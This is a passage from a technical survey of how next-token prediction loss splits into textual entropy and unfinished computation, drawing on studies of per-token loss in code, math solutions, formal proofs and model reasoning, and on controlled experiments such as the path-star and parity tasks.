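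| Valid steps among the eight | Loss when hedging over all eight | Loss of a perfect solver | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, use the standard formula that separates the two costs:

expected loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

H(D) is the entropy of the text, the loss that a perfect predictor with unlimited computation would still incur. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the excess loss that model M incurs because its probabilities differ from the true ones. An author's free choices, such as which letter to use for a variable or which of two valid lemmas to apply, add to the entropy, as do events that the earlier text does not determine. Facts that follow from the context add nothing, however long they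 take to compute. Given 3,523 × 5,573, the digits of the product have zero entropy, so any loss on them is excess.

Unpredictable text and unfinished computation can produce the same loss. A model may have a loss of 0.69 nats at a token because the author was equally likely to write either of two tokens, or because the model narrowed the answer to two candidates, gave them equal probability, and didn't work out which was correct.

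In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the two sources of loss are known. They used a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. Each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Of the 256 possible rules, they used rule 30, whose results are very hard to predict without running it. They drew random rows of 32 cells, hid the first few cells from a language model, and trained it to predict the row after four updates. The hidden cells represent the author's free choice. With three cells hidden, there are eight possible starting rows, and a perfect predictor has a total loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, over the whole output.

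The model's loss converged to the number of hidden bits. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as if the model were running every possible starting row forward and discarding those inconsistent with the output. The program that generated the data never does this search, because it has the full starting row.

Finzi and colleagues compare this to a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that predicts the criminal's name must have inferred it from the evidence, whereas the author may have picked the murderer first and invented the evidence afterwards. Suppose there are eight equally likely suspects and the clues determine which one is guilty. The author's choice of murderer adds 2.08 nats to the book's entropy. A perfect reasoner incurs this loss gradually as the clues appear, and none at the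 reveal. A model that predicts the clues equally well but can't draw the conclusion incurs another 2.08 nats when the detective names the murderer, so its total loss counts the same choice twice.

### Partial credit

Partial work lowers the loss only when it rules out some candidates for the next token. The usual example of partial work that rules out none is parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose the next token depends on the parity of 20 particular digits in a random string of 100. A model that has correctly combined 19 of the 20 can still do no better than guess, because the last digit is equally likely to reverse the answer or leave it unchanged. The loss stays at ln 2 until the model uses all 20.

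A transformer can easily count the ones once it has learned which digits matter. Learning this is hard because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 digits from 100, and a nearly correct choice predicts no better than a coin flip. Even on yes-or-no questions that allow partial success, the first improvements reduce the loss very little. Compared with guessing, a method that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 0.02 nats, and one that is right 51% of the time lowers it by 0.0002.

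Finzi and colleagues show the difference by training language models on three automaton rules. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates directly from the random starting row. The starting row determines the result, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss under every rule. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the loss quickly reached its minimum. Under rule 54, it fell slowly and kept falling with more computation. Under rule 30, it did not improve. The three rules are about equally short and run for the same number of steps, so program length and running time don't predict what a model will learn from the output.

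A model can partly succeed at Rule 54 because the rows contain recognizable patterns that move and collide. It can learn how these patterns behave and predict part of the result without simulating every update. In another experiment with this rule, the researchers compared a model that predicted the result directly with one that first wrote out intermediate rows, much like a chain of thought. The model that wrote out rows did worse with little training compute, but past a threshold it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. Writing out steps can therefore change which partial successes are available for training to improve.

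### Texts that are easy to check and hard to predict

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) examines how much computation an exact prediction can require, using texts that each consist of a logical formula followed by a solution. One of the formulas is "(A1 or not A2 or A3) and (A1 or not A4)". The digits 1101 solve it by making A1, A2 and A4 true and A3 false. It is easy to check a given solution and to compute the relative probability of a complete text, which depends only on the text's length if the solution is correct.

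Predicting the first digit of the solution is much harder. Suppose we want to know whether a formula F has a solution. We can add a new first variable, a switch, and write the formula "the switch is off, or F is true". This formula always has solutions with the switch off, and it has solutions with the switch on exactly when F has a solution. A model with the right next-token probabilities gives "on" a probability above zero only in that case, so we can tell from that probability whether F has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

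Lin and colleagues' result holds regardless of how much data and computation went into training, as long as the model's size and running time grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. They also rule out approximations within any constant factor, even for a model that uses randomness. Polynomial time allows far more computation than a fixed number of layers, so a chain of thought of polynomial length does not remove this limit.

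However, the theorem only weakly constrains training loss, because it guarantees only that a model fails on some formulas. Log loss averages over the texts that occur, so failing on one formula in a million barely raises it. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most collections of easily checked texts are this hard to predict.

Mazor and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss that efficient next-token models can reach. If one-way functions exist, there is text that an ordinary program can generate quickly and another can compress perfectly, but on which every efficient next-token model has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length. The construction is closely related to a long pseudorandom string followed by the short random seed that produced it. A compressor needs to store only the seed. A next-token model must predict the string before it sees the seed, and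 because it cannot distinguish the string from coin flips, it incurs a loss of 0.69 nats on nearly every bit.

*Characterizing pseudoentropy and simplifying pseudorandom generator constructions* (Vadhan and Zheng, 2012) had already shown that this pattern is general. As *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) restates the theorem, if a quantity appears to every efficient observer to have k bits more entropy than it really has, then every efficient predictor has an excess log loss of about k bits. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to whole texts. An efficient program can generate a text token by token with little error if and only if this false entropy, summed over the positions, is small. A computation that a limited predictor can't perform therefore adds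 as much to its log loss as the free choice it resembles.

Part of the difficulty comes from the order of the text. Arnon and colleagues point out that a system able to insert tokens anywhere could write two primes first and then place their product in front of them. Lin and colleagues found that a model that produces hidden symbols before the visible text can similarly pick a solution first and then build a formula around it, but that hidden symbols at the end add no power. Training such a model with log loss is harder, because computing the probability of the author's text exactly would require adding up the contributions of all the hidden strings that could have led to it.

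### Information that a limited model can use

Entropy assumes unlimited computation, so it cannot measure how much a context helps a real network. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace it with a quantity that depends on a family of allowed predictors, V. The family could contain, for example, all transformers with 40 layers and a certain width. Their version of entropy is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach, and usable information is the amount by which seeing the context X lowers that loss for the target Y:

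I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Suppose the context determines which of eight equally likely steps comes next. The mutual information is then 2.08 nats. If the best network in V can only narrow the eight steps to two, the usable information is 1.39 nats. If no network in V does better than assigning all eight steps equal probability, the usable information is zero.

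This lets us divide a model's loss further. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over eight steps, two of which are valid, and the best network of its kind would narrow them to four. The model's loss is 2.08 nats. Of this, 0.69 comes from the author's choice between the two valid steps and another 0.69 from the limits of such networks. The rest arises because training did not find the best network.

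Xu and colleagues use encryption to show that computation can create usable information. An RSA-encrypted message and its decrypted version contain the same information in Shannon's sense, because anyone with the public key and unlimited time could convert either into the other. But a family of language-processing functions can extract plenty of usable information about the message's subject from the decrypted version and almost none from the encrypted one. A chain of thought can help in the same way. Correct steps that follow from the question add no information in Shannon's sense, but the final pass can use what they make explicit.

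*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives a per-example version of the measure, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better without the input.

Finzi and colleagues developed the idea further by asking how much a limited observer can learn from data, as well as how much it can predict. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

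length of the program + expected log loss on the data

The log loss of the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the text that looks random to this observer. The length of the program is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can extract. Pseudorandom text has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although its true entropy is only that of the seed. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. For rule 30 that area is close to zero, because the loss never falls.

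The order of a text's parts doesn't affect the total loss for an observer with unlimited compute. Finzi and colleagues prove that it can when compute is limited, and they tested the effect on chess games. One model read the moves and then the final position, and another read the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. With enough compute, the second model had a higher loss but also learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, it was clearly better than the first at evaluating positions and equally good at chess puzzles. Text that makes a model infer earlier events from later ones can therefore teach it more, even if the model never predicts that text well.

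The researchers also compared web text, chess games and small images. Web text had the most epiplexity, but in all three it was a tiny fraction of the total information. The rest mixes free choices with facts that took too much computation to work out, and the measure doesn't separate them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) refines the definition by setting separate limits on a model's parameters and on its computation when it answers. A longer chain of thought raises the computation limit without changing the parameter limit, and some of what the model couldn't predict may then become predictable.

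### When hedging is the best policy

These calculations almost fully support the incentive claim. Whenever fewer candidates are valid than the model considers possible, it can reduce its log loss by telling the valid ones from the rest, until the loss reaches the entropy of the text. The necessity claim does not follow. If the remaining computation is too deep for the network, or if training has no partial success to build on, the model can do no better than spread its probability across the candidates it can't tell apart, according to how likely each is.

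A model with limited capacity may also reach a lower average loss by hedging on steps that it could learn to solve. Suppose it has room for only one of two skills. The first would solve an eight-way step that occurs in one proof out of ten, saving 0.21 nats per proof on average. The second would raise the probability of 499 ordinary tokens in every proof from 50% to 50.2%, saving 2.08 nats, ten times as much. Training to lower the average loss will favour the second skill. This balance should shift as models improve, because once they predict the common patterns well, hard tokens make up a larger share of the avoidable loss. The size of that share in real proofs and code has to be measured.

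A model that hedges can also find the right step through repeated sampling. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a task on which a model's loss stayed far above the minimum, yet drawing many answers and keeping the best one worked well, because the model still gave good answers enough probability. If a model gives eight candidate steps equal probability, 16 attempts include the right one 88% of the time, and a checker that recognizes it can then select it. This becomes impractical when a text has many such steps and the checker can judge only the complete text. With ten independent steps of this kind, a correct proof would appear about once in a billion attempts.

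## Measurements: where loss falls in proofs, code and prose

Researchers can record a model's loss at each token of a text instead of only the average. These measurements show that a few kinds of token account for much of the loss, while many tokens add almost nothing to it. It is harder to establish why a particular token is difficult to predict.

### Tokens whose loss does not fall

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, tracked the loss of individual tokens during training. They further trained TinyLlama, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics, saving a copy after every billion. They then measured each copy's loss on the same 320,000 or so held-out tokens and fitted a straight line to each token's losses. They counted a token's loss as falling or rising if the line dropped or climbed by more than 0.2. They classed the remaining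 tokens as persistently high or low by comparing the final loss with the average.

Loss stayed low on 51% of the tokens, fell on 26%, rose on 12% and stayed high on 11%. The 11% leaves out some hard tokens. For example, a token whose loss went from 6 to 5.7 nats is in the falling class, although the model still gives it a probability of only about 0.3%.

The paper describes the persistently high losses as "likely" due to aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the text that no predictor could remove. It supports this by examining tokens whose loss kept fluctuating, in both the high and the low class. Most came from messy material such as gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references, though conjunctions, word endings and punctuation in normal text fluctuated too. No predictor could deduce a train's departure time from the line above it in a timetable, for example.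 But a billion-parameter model would also have a persistently high loss at the decisive line of a proof if it could not work that line out, and the classification would not distinguish this from randomness in the text.

Lin, Gou and colleagues went on to select tokens for training. They trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics and used it to calculate

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

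They then trained TinyLlama only on the 60% of tokens with the largest excess. The model's average accuracy on nine sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. For the larger Mistral-7B, the figures were 66.2% and 55.8%.

A token that both models predict badly has little excess loss, so this method tends to discard it. Such tokens include timetable entries and inferences too hard for a network of that size. Discarding both kinds did not hurt the benchmark results, which suggests that small models learn little from tokens that a similar, better-prepared model still can't predict. The researchers tested no model above 7 billion parameters and noted that very large models may behave differently.

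### Code

Much of the text in a program is predictable without any reasoning. *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012) tested n-gram models, which count how often each token has followed the few tokens before it. Their loss was just under 8 bits per token on English text and, in some cases, below 2 bits on Java code. After "for (i = 0; i < 10", for example, almost every programmer continues the same way.

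Java's strict grammar explains only part of this. A model trained on one project always predicted that project better than the other nine, because each project has its own vocabulary and habits. A neural network can therefore reach a low average loss on code partly by learning what programmers repeat, so a low average is weak evidence that it has reproduced their debugging.

The remaining loss depends on the kind of token. In *Multi-task Learning based Pre-trained Language Model for Code Completion* (2020), two models correctly completed 42% and 48% of identifiers (the names of things such as variables and functions) in Java code, and 73% and 87% of keywords such as "if" and "return". Punctuation, the largest group, was much easier to complete than identifiers.

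In *PERPLEXED*, Cooper and Scholak (2024) measured the loss of SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 49,000 Python files. The files had a licence that the model's training data excluded, so the model was less likely to have seen them. The table gives average losses in nats for tokens in function calls.

| Token | Call to an external function | Call to a function defined in another file of the project |
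|---|---|---|
| Name of the function | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Name used as an argument | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Whole number | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Opening bracket | 0.91 | 1.22 |
| String of text | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Comment | 1.49 | 1.90 |

Names are among the easiest tokens here. This seems to contradict the Java result, but the Java figures are accuracies for identifiers in general, while the Python figures are losses inside calls, where programmers often reuse a variable from a few lines above. The losses also vary widely. For names of external functions, the standard deviation is 1.14, more than three times the mean, so most of these names have a loss near zero and a few have a very high one.

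The tokens with the highest loss in the table are in strings and comments, which are mostly ordinary language. A programmer can word an error message in dozens of ways, so high loss there probably reflects free choice more than hidden work.

In calls to functions from another file, ten of the twelve token types that Cooper and Scholak measured were harder to predict. The model processed each file separately, so its input did not include the function's definition. More reasoning would help only partly, because some of the information needed isn't in the preceding text. Tokens that occurred more often tended to have lower loss (correlation −0.32), and nine of the ten worst-predicted tokens occurred only once. Nearly all of the worst-predicted code structures were in passages with syntax errors, which this report covers with the later evidence on compilers and buggy code.

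Newer models also have trouble with keywords. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) compares four code models and finds that their errors and uncertainty fall mostly on identifiers and keywords, and that they mispredict keywords more often than expected. A keyword such as "if", "for" or "return" usually opens a statement, so choosing it means choosing what the program will do next. This fits the idea that statements are hardest to predict at the start, although keywords also occur elsewhere.

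### Written solutions to mathematics problems

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, predicts different solutions to the same set of about 34,000 problems. They wanted to know which solutions make the best training data, but their measurements also show where a solution is hard to predict. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss in nats. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as it would be between two equally likely tokens.

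One set of solutions came from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Over the four quarters of these solutions, perplexity was 1.97, 1.59, 1.54 and 1.67. The beginning was the hardest part, and the end was slightly harder than the middle. These are some of the tokens that added most to the loss in the first quarter:

| Token | Share of tokens | Average loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
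|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3.84% | 0.42 | 12,850 |
| "Let" | 0.22% | 4.07 | 7,083 |
| "1" | 2.70% | 0.30 | 6,427 |
| Line break | 0.13% | 6.11 | 6,112 |
| "To" | 0.29% | 2.10 | 4,926 |
| "Since" | 0.13% | 4.38 | 4,608 |

"Let" added more than half as much total loss as "the", although "the" was nearly 18 times as common. An average loss of 4.07 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. "Let", "To" and "Since" often open a solution or a step, where the writer introduces a symbol, states an aim or gives a reason. The digit 1, which often appears inside calculations, usually had low loss.

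The first word of a step can have a high loss even when no unwritten thinking came before it. Qian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solve the problems itself and kept one correct solution to each. The model chose every token of these solutions in a single pass from the text so far, yet "Let" had an average loss of 5.05 nats and "To" one of 2.53. A stronger model had tidied up the solutions, which may have made some openings less predictable, but "Let" also competes with many other acceptable openings.

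Changes of style can raise loss even more. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 corrected the small model's solutions and was told to keep their style, but it often added explanatory headings such as "Key elements". The token "Key" had an average loss of 12.64 nats, about six times the loss from predicting one of eight equally likely proof steps. A larger Qwen model kept closer to the original style, and its corrected solutions had an overall perplexity of 1.46, slightly below the 1.52 of the uncorrected ones. A standard rewrite by GPT-5.2 raised perplexity to 1.85. The wording of a solution can therefore affect its loss more than corrections to its logic do.

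The token table groups tokens by spelling, so the average for "1" combines digits that follow from simple arithmetic with digits that belong to a surprising construction. A rare symbol with a loss of 8 nats in one proof would not appear in the table. NuminaMath is also an imperfect sample of human writing, since language models wrote or reformatted many of its solutions.

### Formal proofs

Formal proofs make it easier to separate routine steps from ideas. In Coq, a program that checks proofs, the author writes a series of commands called tactics. Common tactics like "apply" and "rewrite" often take an argument, such as the name of a lemma or an expression.

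Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour (2018), in *On the Naturalness of Proofs*, trained simple models on 17 Coq projects. An n-gram model had a loss of 3.52 bits per token, compared with 6 to 8 bits for such models on natural language. Adding a cache, which stores sequences from the same file, reduced the loss to 2.28 bits and raised the share of correct first guesses from 56% to 70%. Most of the longest tokens in these proofs are names of other theorems, and the cache seems to have predicted many of them from earlier uses. A lemma may thus be hard to predict the first time but very easy to predict when the author uses it again ten lines later. The loss was lower still on proofs from another system, HOL Light, but the software had generated those records, so they are poor evidence about human text.

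The Coq averages combine tactics and their arguments. An example that Hellendoorn and colleagues take from the Coq manual shows why the distinction matters. In a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the main step applies an earlier hypothesis to the expression 3q − 2p. The tactic, "apply", is one of the most common in the language, but the expression contains the idea of the proof. If p² = 2q², then (3p − 4q)² = 2(3q − 2p)², and 3q − 2p is smaller than q. Every solution in positive whole numbers would therefore lead to a smaller one, which can't go on forever.

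Anyone can check this with a few lines of algebra, but the author had to find the coefficients first. A model not trained on the argument would probably predict "apply" easily and have a high loss on the numbers that follow. A current model may have memorized the proof from the manual, in which case its loss on those numbers would be low without any search. An average of 2.28 bits per token is compatible with a very large loss on a few such expressions.

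### Forking tokens in model-written reasoning

Researchers have also looked for hard tokens in the chains of thought that models write themselves. They usually measure entropy, which describes how uncertain the model is before the next token appears:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every possible next token and gives the average loss the model would have if the next token were drawn from its own probabilities.

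Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and collected over a million tokens of its reasoning. Entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a coin flip, at 20%. These figures imply that the top fifth of tokens had at least 26 times as much total entropy as the bottom half.

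The tokens with the highest entropy were often words that connected one part of the reasoning to the next, such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait". The most predictable tokens completed words, pieces of code or mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because the reasoning can branch there.

They tested this interpretation by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. Lowering it at forking tokens reduced AIME scores more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it worked much better at forking tokens than at other tokens, where it could produce nonsense.

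They also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with updating on all tokens, this improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025, and made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter one. Updating only on the other 80% worked much worse. In a 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same before and after this training, so earlier training had largely determined where the model was uncertain.

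However, most forks are not strategic decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens, which set the course of a solution, are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but that fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others affect only the phrasing or a detail of the calculation. For example, a model may be uncertain whether the next word is "since" or "because" but not about the mathematics. High-entropy planning tokens therefore make up less than 3% of the text. This is close to the rate in a remark Newman cited, that reasoning comes up once every twenty or thirty words, although he was not discussing model-written solutions.

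We can't transfer these percentages to human proofs and papers. A chain of thought includes much of the search, with doubts and abandoned attempts that a published proof omits. The model also wrote each token after a single pass, so it rarely wrote one to which that pass gave a very low probability. A human author can work for an afternoon to find a construction to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand. Improbable tokens like these matter most for studying how one pass compresses an author's deliberation.

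Entropy can miss hard tokens in human text as well. If a model gives 93% of its probability to the wrong proof step, its entropy is low but its loss is high. Finding hard tokens in human writing therefore requires measuring the loss on what the author wrote, including in the later experiments that add thinking before each prediction.

### Separating a free choice from a hard inference

A high loss at the start of a proof step can reflect the author's free choice or an inference that the model did not complete. The token may also begin the name of an obscure theorem or depend on a definition in another paper. The model could have worked out the token only if it could be inferred from the available text.

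A test could use formal proofs published after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized them. At each hard token, the experimenters would collect the plausible next steps and run a proof-search program to see which lead to a complete proof. If several do, part of the loss comes from the author's free choice among them. The number of valid steps found is only a lower limit, since the search may miss a proof that exists.

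Researchers would then add any missing definitions to the context and replace obscure names with familiar ones. If the loss disappeared, the cause was missing information or an obscure name. Finally, the model would reason in writing before predicting the token, without seeing the author's continuation, and a control would replace that reasoning with the same amount of meaningless filler. If loss fell more with reasoning than with filler, this would show that the token depended on an inference the model could make with written steps but had not completed in one pass.

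The size of this extra fall would measure how much of the loss came from unfinished inference. If reasoning barely helped although only one step was valid, the inference was probably too hard for the model even with written steps. Reasoning might also raise the loss by making the model confident in a valid step that the author didn't take. The experimenters would have to average over many chains of thought and treat different wordings of the same step as one.

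Several studies provide parts of this test. Finzi and colleagues' automaton experiment fixed the amount of free choice exactly, but used artificial data. The reference model in *RHO-1* helps identify tokens that more suitable training would make predictable, but it does not separate free choices from very hard inferences.

*Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026) studies a model that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Under teacher forcing, the researchers record the rank of the true next token among the model's predictions, separately for identifiers, keywords, literals such as numbers, operators and punctuation. A compiled program largely determines what the source code must calculate, but compilers usually discard the names of local variables. A poor rank at an operator would therefore suggest that the model failed to infer the calculation, while a poor rank at a variable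 name would suggest that the name was lost in compilation.

None of these studies combines the pieces on proofs that people wrote, and it is unclear whether anyone else has done so.

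## Controlled training: when networks learn the step and when they guess

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by generating text from a rule they wrote. They then know which tokens need hidden work, how much each one needs, and often whether a network of a given size could do it. They can train a network on the finished text and check whether it learns the hidden step or only spreads probability across possible answers.

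### One hard token in an easy text

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the path-star task so that each answer has exactly one hard token. The puzzle is a star-shaped graph with a hub and several arms, and each node has a random number. The text lists all the edges in shuffled order, each written from the hub outwards, then gives the hub and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the hub to the goal.

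Suppose the hub is 17, it has five arms, and the path to the goal is 17, 8, 63, 31, 44. The model can find the first step by working backwards from 44. The only edge that ends at 44 starts at 31, the only edge that ends at 31 starts at 63, and the only edge that ends at 63 starts at 8. These three lookups identify the right arm without trial and error.

The later steps are much easier under teacher forcing. The training text supplies the 8, so the model only has to find the edge that starts at 8 and copy the node at its other end. It can do the same at each later node without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

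A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained 36-layer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, were each given 200,000 training graphs. When the graphs had up to ten arms, all three models learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they did about as well as picking an arm at random. With five arms, where chance is 20%, they wrote the correct path 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2% of the time.

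When the experimenters supplied a random neighbour of the hub as the first step, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. Training itself was difficult with 20 arms. Given the correct first node, the small transformer followed even 40-node arms almost perfectly, so accumulating errors, the worry attributed to LeCun, were not the problem either.

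Two changes to the training text made a large difference. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large wrote the whole path correctly on graphs whose paths have five nodes, including the hub.

| Arms | Chance | Ordinary training | Path written from goal to hub | Answer hidden from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
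| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Writing the path backwards works for the same reason a chain of thought does. The model can find each node with only one lookup from the node it just wrote, and by the time it reaches the arm's first node, the text contains all the intermediate results.

The last column shows the results of teacherless training, in which Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the input with dummy symbols, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that the model learned the backward trace one lookup at a time. GPT-2 Large had to complete the trace in a single pass to write the first node correctly, so the network could carry out the computation, even though it had not learned to do so with ordinary training.

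Teacherless training is not a reliable fix. GPT-2 Large failed on the graph with two arms of 20 nodes, the small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba never succeeded. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that the method did not work consistently.

### Why training misses the solution

To test whether the shortcut distracts the model from the hard token, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. With five arms, its accuracy was still at chance (18.9%). *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the early decision as receiving too little gradient signal, but in this test the first node received all of it. Giving hard tokens more weight in the loss would therefore probably not have helped.

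The model lacks feedback on the intermediate steps. In the example, 31 and 63 are the intermediate results of the backward trace. If the model had to work them out from the goal, predicting them would teach it parts of the trace, but teacher forcing gives it an easier way to predict them. Training on the first node alone doesn't reward a partly correct method. If the network had ten possible operations for each of three lookups, there would be 1,000 combinations, and one wrong operation would usually lead to an unrelated node. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a token grows exponentially with the number of steps. Exceptions include very short paths and networks that have already seen the steps written out.

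Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gave small eight-layer transformers new graphs throughout training so that they could not memorize a fixed set. The models still failed after 100 million examples, even on graphs with nine nodes. They spread their probability evenly over the hub's neighbours. With two arms, this produces a loss of 0.69 nats on one token of the answer and none on the rest, and training does not reduce the loss further.

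Several small changes made the task learnable on small graphs. Hiding or replacing some of the path's nodes in the input worked, as did training the model to rank all the remaining nodes instead of predicting only the next one. Some of Frydenlund's other changes left the shortcut fully available. One let the goal be any node on the arm instead of always the last. In the example, the trace takes one lookup if the goal is 63 and two if it is 31. A model can learn these short traces and extend them. Mixing arms of different lengths also helped.

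Frydenlund concludes that the original task is unlearnable because it gives the model no easier versions of the hidden work to learn from. Another experiment supports the idea that the obstacle is tracing an arm rather than choosing between arms. Before answering, models had to write the first and last node of every arm in a fixed order. This only required following each arm from one end to the other, but they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs.

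This makes the path-star failure less alarming for ordinary text. Proofs and programs contain short hidden steps as well as long ones, so a model is rarely trained on only the hardest version of an inference. But Frydenlund's remedies worked less well as graphs grew, and the experiments used at most five arms and 15 nodes per path. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects fiction, where an author may plan the resolution before writing the conflict that leads to it. They did not test this, and a novel contains many more partial clues to its ending than a shuffled list of edges does.

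### Parity with and without steps

Parity is an even clearer example of a problem whose solution exists but is hard to learn. In the simplest version, the answer depends on every bit in the string, and a shallow transformer can compute it for strings of any length by counting the ones.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find the parity of a bit string, using texts that either gave only the answer or first listed the running parity after each bit. For the string 1011, the running parities are odd, odd, even, odd. Each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit, so every written step is easy to learn. When three quarters of the texts included these steps, the models soon answered correctly by writing them out.

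On the texts without steps, the models did no better than chance. Gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, makes many small adjustments that each lower the loss slightly. On parity, a nearly complete method is no better than guessing, so small adjustments toward the solution don't lower the loss. Researchers believe that the number of examples neural networks need to learn parity without the steps grows exponentially with the length of the string.

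Tsilivis and colleagues' models eventually learned to answer correctly on strings of 11 or 12 bits. But there are only 2,048 strings of 11 bits, so a long training run includes all of them, and the models may have memorized the answers. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and training on roughly ten million sequences did not help at that length.

Frydenlund cites a construction by Hu and colleagues that turns a parity problem into a path-star graph where the model predicts only the first node. Learning to predict that node in general must therefore be at least as hard as learning parity.

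### Removing the written steps gradually

A network can sometimes learn to do written work internally if training removes the writing gradually. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write out long multiplication before giving the product. They then kept training the models while deleting the working from its beginning onward, eight tokens on each pass through the training data, until only the question and answer remained.

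Their main model was GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. It was trained on 808,000 examples for each problem size, far too few for it to memorize the possible products. The table gives the share of products it got completely right without writing out intermediate steps.

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working at the start | Trained on answers only | Working gradually removed |
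|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored 4% on four-digit problems when it had to answer directly, although it had only five worked examples in its prompt and no special training. In an earlier method, two of the same researchers and others trained one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. GPT-2 Small trained this way scored 97% on four-digit problems but only 10% on five-digit ones.

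The nine-digit result is the best evidence in these experiments that a network can compress written work, but the network compresses less serial work than the 246 tokens suggest. The products of individual digits don't depend on each other, so a network can compute many of them at once, and long multiplication is among the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. The model also used a separate pass for each digit of its answer, rather than one pass for the whole product. It wrote the last digit first and could use the digits it had already written.

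Training was also fragile. When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens at a time instead of eight, it failed on seven-digit problems. Removing the working from the end instead of the beginning also gave much worse results, perhaps because it left the model only a few positions in which to do the final steps. Two nine-digit runs were identical except for the random seed, but only one learned to multiply without writing out the steps. On 11-digit problems, the model could not learn to answer without writing any working, although a version that still wrote part of it got more than 70% right.

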